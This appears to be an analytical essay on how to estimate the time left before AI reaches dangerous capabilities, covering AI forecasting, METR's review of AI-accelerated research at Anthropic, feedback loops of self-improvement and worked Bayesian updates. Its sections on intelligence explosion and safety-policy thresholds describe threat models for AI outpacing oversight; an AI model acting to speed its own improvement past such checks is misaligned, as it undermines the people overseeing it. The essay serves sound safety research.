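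Tests on past questions are less trustworthy than tests on live ones because information about the outcome can leak into them. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) discusses AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also tested it on 64 live markets, too few to tell its accuracy apart from the market's.

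AI may also be matching good forecasters by doing more research. A forecaster who works with Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that people often substitute judgment for analysis they have no time to do. Preseen's agent, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. If thoroughness explains most of the progress, AI could equal superforecasters even with worse judgment. Its forecasting results would then be weak evidence of how well it can choose research directions, where there may be nothing to look up.

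### Harder questions

General judgment should carry over to questions that offer little practice or feedback. The best available test is conditional questions, such as what would happen if a government passed a certain law. These resolve only if the condition is met, so past data is scarcer. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought in November 2026 that AI was still behind top superforecasters. They were preparing a new benchmark.

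Even a perfect conditional forecast can lead to bad advice. Companies often hire consultants when they're in trouble, so profits may fall more often at companies that hire them, even if the consultants help. An adviser needs to know what the decision itself would cause. To test whether AI can work this out, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing, and play on many times. The game's outcomes can be checked, so success would show that AI can tell causation from correlation in the game, but not that it can do so in real politics.

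Forecasts of rare events are difficult to test because good and bad ones get almost the same scores. Suppose each of many unrelated disasters has a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 3%. Researchers would need nearly 800 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that the first forecaster is better, and only about eight of the disasters would happen. For forecasts decades ahead, they can't collect that much evidence in time to use it.

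Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. These misses may be one large correlated error, since advances in AI tend to arrive together. They may also show that relying on historical rates, which works well elsewhere, fails when the rate of change is itself changing. Either way, an AI's good record of forecasting elections and share prices is a poor reason to trust its forecast of how much time is left for safety work.

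### Strategic advice

Forecasts become advice when someone uses them to compare options. In simple form, a plan's value is the sum of each outcome's probability under that plan multiplied by how good the outcome would be. Better forecasting improves the probabilities, but it doesn't supply a plan nobody has thought of, determine what the client should want, or account for a rival's response. That response also makes practice harder, because following the advice changes the situation that was forecast.

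There is little evidence on whether AI is catching up here. A series of studies would settle the question if experts compared AI and human plans, policy analyses or business decisions without knowing who produced them, and if the comparison were repeated over several generations of models. GDPval's blind comparisons come closest, but its graders judge the document rather than the results of relying on it. A well-written plan can still be a bad one, and Si and colleagues found that AI's research ideas lost their advantage over human ideas once people carried them out.

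Trading profits are weak evidence of progress on hard-to-verify skills, although a bet is a decision with money at stake. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the September Cup, had earned 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi, and that a developer behind Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second return is among the best in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme result from a very large group of bettors. Both traders also bet on questions that events settle, and a small bet barely affects the event.

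Unlike forecasting, simulated businesses and negotiation games require an agent to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions and respond to others. But the designers fix the rules and a program calculates the profit, so an agent can learn to win through practice. A high score is therefore better evidence of planning in a familiar setting than of judgment in an unfamiliar one.

A better study would recruit about 800 small companies facing a similar decision, such as whether to open a second branch. Half, chosen at random, would get advice from an experienced consultant and the rest from an AI, with the same information and deadline. Experts would grade all the advice blind, and a year later the researchers would check how many companies had met targets set in advance. With 390 companies in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share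 that met their targets.

The experts should also grade advice on the same cases from models one and two years older. This would show whether the advice was improving, and the study wouldn't need more companies. Comparing the grades with the outcomes would then show whether the grades had predicted success. If they had, later studies could rely on grades alone and finish in weeks. This would matter most for decisions such as how a government should respond to a rival's military build-up, because nobody will ever find 800 similar cases.

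## How each sign should change an estimate of buffer time

The evidence on messy work, transfer, open-ended training, research and forecasting mostly concerns the second premise of the buffer argument, that AI improves more slowly at judgment than at verifiable tasks. Even if that is true, the first premise, that dangerous capabilities need AI with good judgment, could be false. If people supply the judgment and AI does the engineering quickly, research might speed up enough to use up the buffer before models' judgment catches up. An estimate of the buffer should therefore start with whether much of it is left.

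### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

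The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, that help contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

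People still supply most of the judgment. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year.

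Rodriguez also quotes an Anthropic researcher who said that very promising directions had emerged because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Trying many ideas reduces the need for good judgment about which to try. If one in ten of a researcher's ideas works, trying ten gives a 65% chance that at least one does. A researcher with far better taste, whose ideas work 40% of the time, has only a 40% chance of success if they try one. The method needs computing power and experiments that quickly show which ideas work, but a lot of research on making models more capable has such experiments.

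METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic progress would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR doesn't take money from AI companies, but Mother Jones reports that critics doubt it can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project, which the co-author declined. The redacted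 evidence should still count for something, since it persuaded people who had seen the data, but for less than evidence other researchers could examine.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

The benchmark trend may exaggerate the acceleration. Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez puts the speed-up at about 1.4 times after allowing for that jump. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also got 1.4 when it included models from every developer, and between 1.1 and 2.9 when it varied other parts of the analysis. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or it may tune its models less closely to the tests than they do.

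Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores are only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left unredacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. That is fair, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR's judgment.

A change in training methods could also have caused a temporary burst. In April, Epoch AI attributed the faster progress on three of its four measures to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 analysis, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing power. METR's latest figures show no slowdown yet. Time horizons now double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year, which matches the rate in the earlier analysis.

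Spending is the most important rival explanation. Naam summarises an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes similar doubts, including from OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees speaking for themselves. Some sceptics objected to the lack of public evidence, and others noted that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

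METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause the acceleration. But AI companies also need computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

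Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute fixed, AI would have to multiply labour by 3.5 to double progress. If research compute grows in step with labour, doubling both doubles progress, and labour accounts for 55% of the proportional gain. As a rough check, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Tadepalli doesn't deny that Anthropic has sped up. Rodriguez reports that he had earlier tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by what he found. How much of the acceleration comes from labour and how much from compute matters mainly for the future, because an acceleration that needs ever more compute will weaken if the company can't keep buying it. Dependence on compute also gives governments a way to slow the process, and Tadepalli thinks his result favours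 rules that restrict research compute.

OpenAI's experience is another reason to doubt the 80%. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, although its researchers also use AI heavily. Anthropic may get more out of its models, or something other than AI may explain much of the difference between the companies.

Employees' impressions of their own productivity are inconclusive. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People may spend the time they save on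 work that wasn't worth doing before.

The amount of code Anthropic produces is better evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, points out that this doesn't mean 8 times as much research. But if the code is as good as before, every economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour with research compute fixed produces about 1.5 times the progress. That would be a large speed-up from coding, a verifiable skill, without any improvement in AI's research taste.

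Anthropic has probably sped up on well-specified tasks, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether its pace is closer to 1.4 times or twice what it was, or whether AI accounts for most of the increase.

### How the buffer can shrink while the gap stays

Faster research can bring dangerous capabilities closer even if AI's judgment is as many doublings behind its verifiable skills at each stage as before, because each doubling takes less time. In the invented example of a capability that needs a 160-hour judgment horizon, the verifiable horizon reaches 160 hours in 8 months and the judgment horizon in 42. If AI assistance makes both horizons double twice as often, they take 4 and 21 months, and the delay between them falls from 34 months to 17.

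But METR's finding may not extend to judgment. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program or language model can grade, and not to messy ones. If progress on judgment in the example doesn't speed up, judgment still takes 42 months to reach the required level.

The buffer would shrink much more if dangerous capabilities didn't depend on AI's judgment at all. Researchers might keep choosing the research directions while AI agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, testing ten times as many ideas. A company could then build a dangerous system even though no existing model could have planned the research.

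How far this could go depends partly on whether the acceleration causes further acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) models the process as a set of feedback loops. The strength of each loop is a product of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Suppose a 1% gain in capability raises researchers' output by 0.8%, and each extra 1% of output raises capability by 0.5%. The product is 0.4, so a 1% gain leads to another 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, for a total of about 1.7%. Successive gains shrink toward zero if the product is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

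Wu's rough calculation suggests that the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain themselves but are getting stronger. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple example, that means a product of 0.1 to 0.2, which would add 11% to 25% to each gain. Both estimates date from September, so they couldn't use METR's findings, and Naam stresses that he could be wrong and that better data is needed. Wu also thinks AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work, in which case the loop could strengthen while the judgment gap remained.

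### Three hypotheses and a worked update

Three hypotheses cover the main possibilities:

- **A, the gap persists:** dangerous capabilities need AI with good judgment, and AI's judgment isn't catching up.
- **B, the gap is closing:** dangerous capabilities need AI with good judgment, and AI's judgment is catching up.
- **C, judgment isn't needed:** AI's verifiable skills, with people supplying the judgment, are enough.

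Someone might start by giving these hypotheses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, with buffers of 48, 18 and 6 months. These numbers, and the others in this example, are invented to show the method. The expected buffer is the average weighted by probability:

0.5 × 48 + 0.3 × 18 + 0.2 × 6 = 30.6 months

Now suppose blind experts accept AI-produced research. The person judges that this had a 10% chance of happening under A, 40% under B and 20% under C. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, giving 0.05, 0.12 and 0.04, and then divides each result by their total, 0.21. The probability that the gap is closing is now 57%, and the expected buffer falls to 22.9 months.

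Suppose instead that AI research accelerates but AI's judgment doesn't improve. The person gives this a 10% chance under A and B, and 50% under C, where fast engineering is enough and judgment isn't needed. The expected buffer falls to 19.7 months because most of the probability moves to C. The table shows the effect of each result on its own, including the two opposite results. Percentages are rounded.

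| Evidence | A: gap persists | B: gap is closing | C: judgment isn't needed | Expected buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 30% | 20% | 30.6 months |
| Blind experts accept AI research | 24% | 57% | 19% | 22.9 months |
| Blind experts reject it | 57% | 23% | 20% | 32.7 months |
| Research accelerates without better judgment | 28% | 17% | 56% | 19.7 months |
| No such acceleration | 55% | 33% | 12% | 33.0 months |

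Rejection adds only two months to the estimate, while acceptance removes almost eight, because the person already thought rejection was 79% likely. Anyone who would shorten their estimate after a success has to lengthen it after a failure, but the two changes needn't be the same size.

The average can also be a poor guide to planning. Someone whose safety project will take a year needs to know the chance that the buffer is shorter than a year. In this example, only hypothesis C gives a buffer that short. Acceleration without better judgment raises the chance of C from 20% to 56%. If experts accept AI research, the chance falls slightly, from 20% to 19%, even though the average buffer also gets shorter.

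How much to update depends on the dispute over Anthropic's spending. If money and computing power could have produced the same acceleration whether or not AI needs judgment, acceleration is more likely under A and B than the example assumes. Raising both chances from 10% to 30% gives an expected buffer of 27.7 months instead of 19.7. A reader who accepts Imas and Garicano's explanation should shorten their estimate much less than one who accepts METR's 80%.

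### What to look for, and what would count against it

The next table applies the same reasoning to each main sign. A strong sign is at least four times as likely under the hypothesis it favours as under A, a moderate one two to four times, and a weak one less than twice. These ratings are rough judgments and assume the false reading has been ruled out.

| What to observe | Favours | Strength | Most common false reading | Opposite result, which should lengthen the estimate |
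|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed set of messy tasks, agents' time horizon grows faster than on verifiable benchmarks | B | Moderate | People have learned which tasks to give the agents | The agents' horizon on those tasks barely grows while benchmark horizons keep doubling |
| Training only on mathematics and code makes a leading model's research plans better, as rated by blind experts | B | Strong | The model has only learned to give complete, well-presented answers | More such training raises mathematics scores but not the experts' ratings |
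| Experts' ratings keep rising as a company trains a model on open-ended tasks, including in fields it left out of training | B | Strong | The model has learned to exploit the judge model | Experts' ratings peak early, however much computing power the company adds |
| Blind experts accept research on questions the agents chose, and the findings hold up a year later | B | Strong | The ideas look original because nobody has tried them | Agents keep failing where human newcomers with the same time and budget succeed |
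| AI matches top forecasters on conditional questions, without seeing market prices | B | Weak | AI has copied the market or simply done more research | AI stays well behind on these questions as its other forecasts improve |
| Companies do as well with AI's strategic advice as with a consultant's | B | Moderate | Graders have rewarded a well-written plan | Companies that get AI's advice do clearly worse, and newer models don't reduce the difference |
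| AI research speeds up although models' judgment hasn't improved | C | Strong | The company has spent more on experiments or caught up with its rivals | Research returns to its old pace while the company keeps using AI heavily |

Forecasting gets the lowest rating because AI can train on past questions, so it could forecast well while its judgment in other areas remained far behind. The transfer experiment gets a high rating because success would undermine the main reason to expect the gap to persist. Strategic advice falls in between because following it has real consequences, but helping a shop choose a location is very different from directing a research programme.

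A result opposite to one of these signs should lengthen the estimate of buffer time only if the test could have detected progress. Two rejected papers, a flat score near a test's maximum, or a pass/fail grade that every model misses by a wide margin should not lengthen it.

The most convincing evidence may come too late. Waiting a year to see whether research findings hold up makes sense if the buffer is 48 months, but under hypothesis C the buffer is only six months. Decision-makers will often have to act on first ratings and revise later.

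### Evidence that shares a source

Several rows in the table may change at once because one new model does better on everything. Multiplying the results as if they were independent would then count much of the same evidence more than once.

Suppose experts judging blind accept a model's research, the same model then does well on freelance projects, and each result on its own has chances of 10%, 40% and 20% under the three hypotheses. A model good enough to satisfy the experts would probably do well on freelance projects too, so the chances of the second result should be estimated given the first. If those chances are 70%, 80% and 75%, the second result only reduces the expected buffer from 22.9 to 22.3 months. Treating the two results as independent would cut it to 18.9 months and raise the probability that the gap is closing to 79%.

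Measurements can also share an error. Lewis notes that both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons accelerated in 2024. Both depend on benchmark results, so a common flaw in measurement could explain the agreement. Two studies that use the same judge model could also agree because of a shared error, as could a dozen commentators who have all read METR's report.

A second sign is most useful when its result could easily have been different. Testing a different company's model, with different experts grading a different kind of work, adds much more evidence than testing the first model again. A transfer experiment would also be fairly independent of freelance scores, because it tests why judgment improves as well as whether it does.

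### Write the threshold down first

People can usually reconcile a surprising result with their earlier view after the fact. Committing to a threshold beforehand makes that harder. Greenblatt gave an example in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. One reading of the title's claim is that AI helps Anthropic as much as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely, but said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it.

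In his formula, four times the labour with unchanged research compute produces about 2.1 times the progress, close to METR's later estimate for Anthropic. According to the newsletter thezvi, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Because he had given numbers, everyone could see how wrong he had been. The newsletter's author had already expected something like METR's result and made only minor changes to his own forecasts. That is also reasonable, because the right size for an update depends on what someone expected before the news.

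Anthropic's experience shows how a written threshold can still fail. Its safety policy sets the threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures.

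A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. It's also unclear whether the line should count all of the acceleration or only AI's share. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the line. A few days before METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it might cross the line imminently. A later filing said that Anthropic had crossed it, based partly on what the company expected from its next models.

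A good threshold therefore covers the uncertain case as well. It could require action once there is an even chance that the true figure is above 2, for example, so that nobody has to argue about the second decimal place. It should also name the measurement, the date, who decides, and how much the estimate will change. For expert ratings, someone might write:

- The test is 40 papers by agents and 40 by researchers, graded blind by the end of 2027.
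- If experts accept the agents' papers at least as often as the researchers', the expected buffer falls from 31 months to 23.
- If they accept the agents' papers less than a third as often, it rises to 33 months.
- Anything in between leaves it unchanged until a larger study.

A rule for changing the estimate after a disappointing result matters as much as a rule for changing it after an impressive one. Without it, a person can shorten their estimate after every impressive result and ignore every disappointing one, so the estimate can only fall.

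### How forecasters read the autumn's evidence

METR's report led several well-known forecasters to expect dangerous AI sooner. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it showed that Anthropic had already crossed its line. She said that some of the evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also called for far more and better evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects an intelligence explosion (a runaway feedback loop of AI improving AI) in 2027. In his scenario, research doesn't reach twice its normal speed until early 2027, so METR's finding would put the real world a few months ahead.

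Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong, and that the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. These are striking changes from people who have followed the subject for years, but they rest largely on one report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate investigations would be. Mother Jones reports that most people worried about such risks still expect the extreme ones in a few years rather than a few months.

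Cotra and Kokotajlo's view depends on the acceleration continuing. Both should lengthen their forecasts if Anthropic's next few models improve no faster than those before October 2025, even though its staff use AI just as much. They should do the same if the redacted evidence is released and shows that extra research compute explained most of the speed-up. For Kokotajlo, a long period in which AI assisted researchers but made no important contributions of its own would be further evidence against an explosion in 2027.

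Naam, by contrast, argues that agents' performance on real work is falling further behind their performance on benchmarks. He should change his mind if agents' 80% horizon on a fixed set of real research tasks begins to double as fast as their benchmark horizon. Kapoor's doubts rest on the shadow evaluations, in which agents tested good ideas badly and then abandoned them. He should become less doubtful if, in a repeat of those evaluations, the original researchers accept the agents' papers and the logs show agents changing direction when the evidence warrants it.

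In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson doubts that large gains in mathematics and coding would soon transform society, because he sees little spillover into most other jobs. If those gains transferred strongly to work that nobody had trained a model to do, that would be strong evidence against his view.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Naam and Kapoor mainly show that agents still do poorly without people, which is evidence that the gap hasn't closed. METR's report is mainly about how much faster people work with agents, which is relevant to whether AI needs good judgment at all. An agent that fails half its assignments can still double a team's output if the failures are easy to spot and the team can run ten agents at once.

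An AI company could test this by choosing some of its research teams at random and limiting them to older models for two months, with the same computing power as the other teams. If the limited teams made nearly as much progress as the others, METR's 80% would be far too high, and Cotra and Kokotajlo would have good reason to lengthen their forecasts. If they made half as much, people working with agents would already be using up the buffer, and there might not be much more time even if Naam and Kapoor were right about the agents' judgment.
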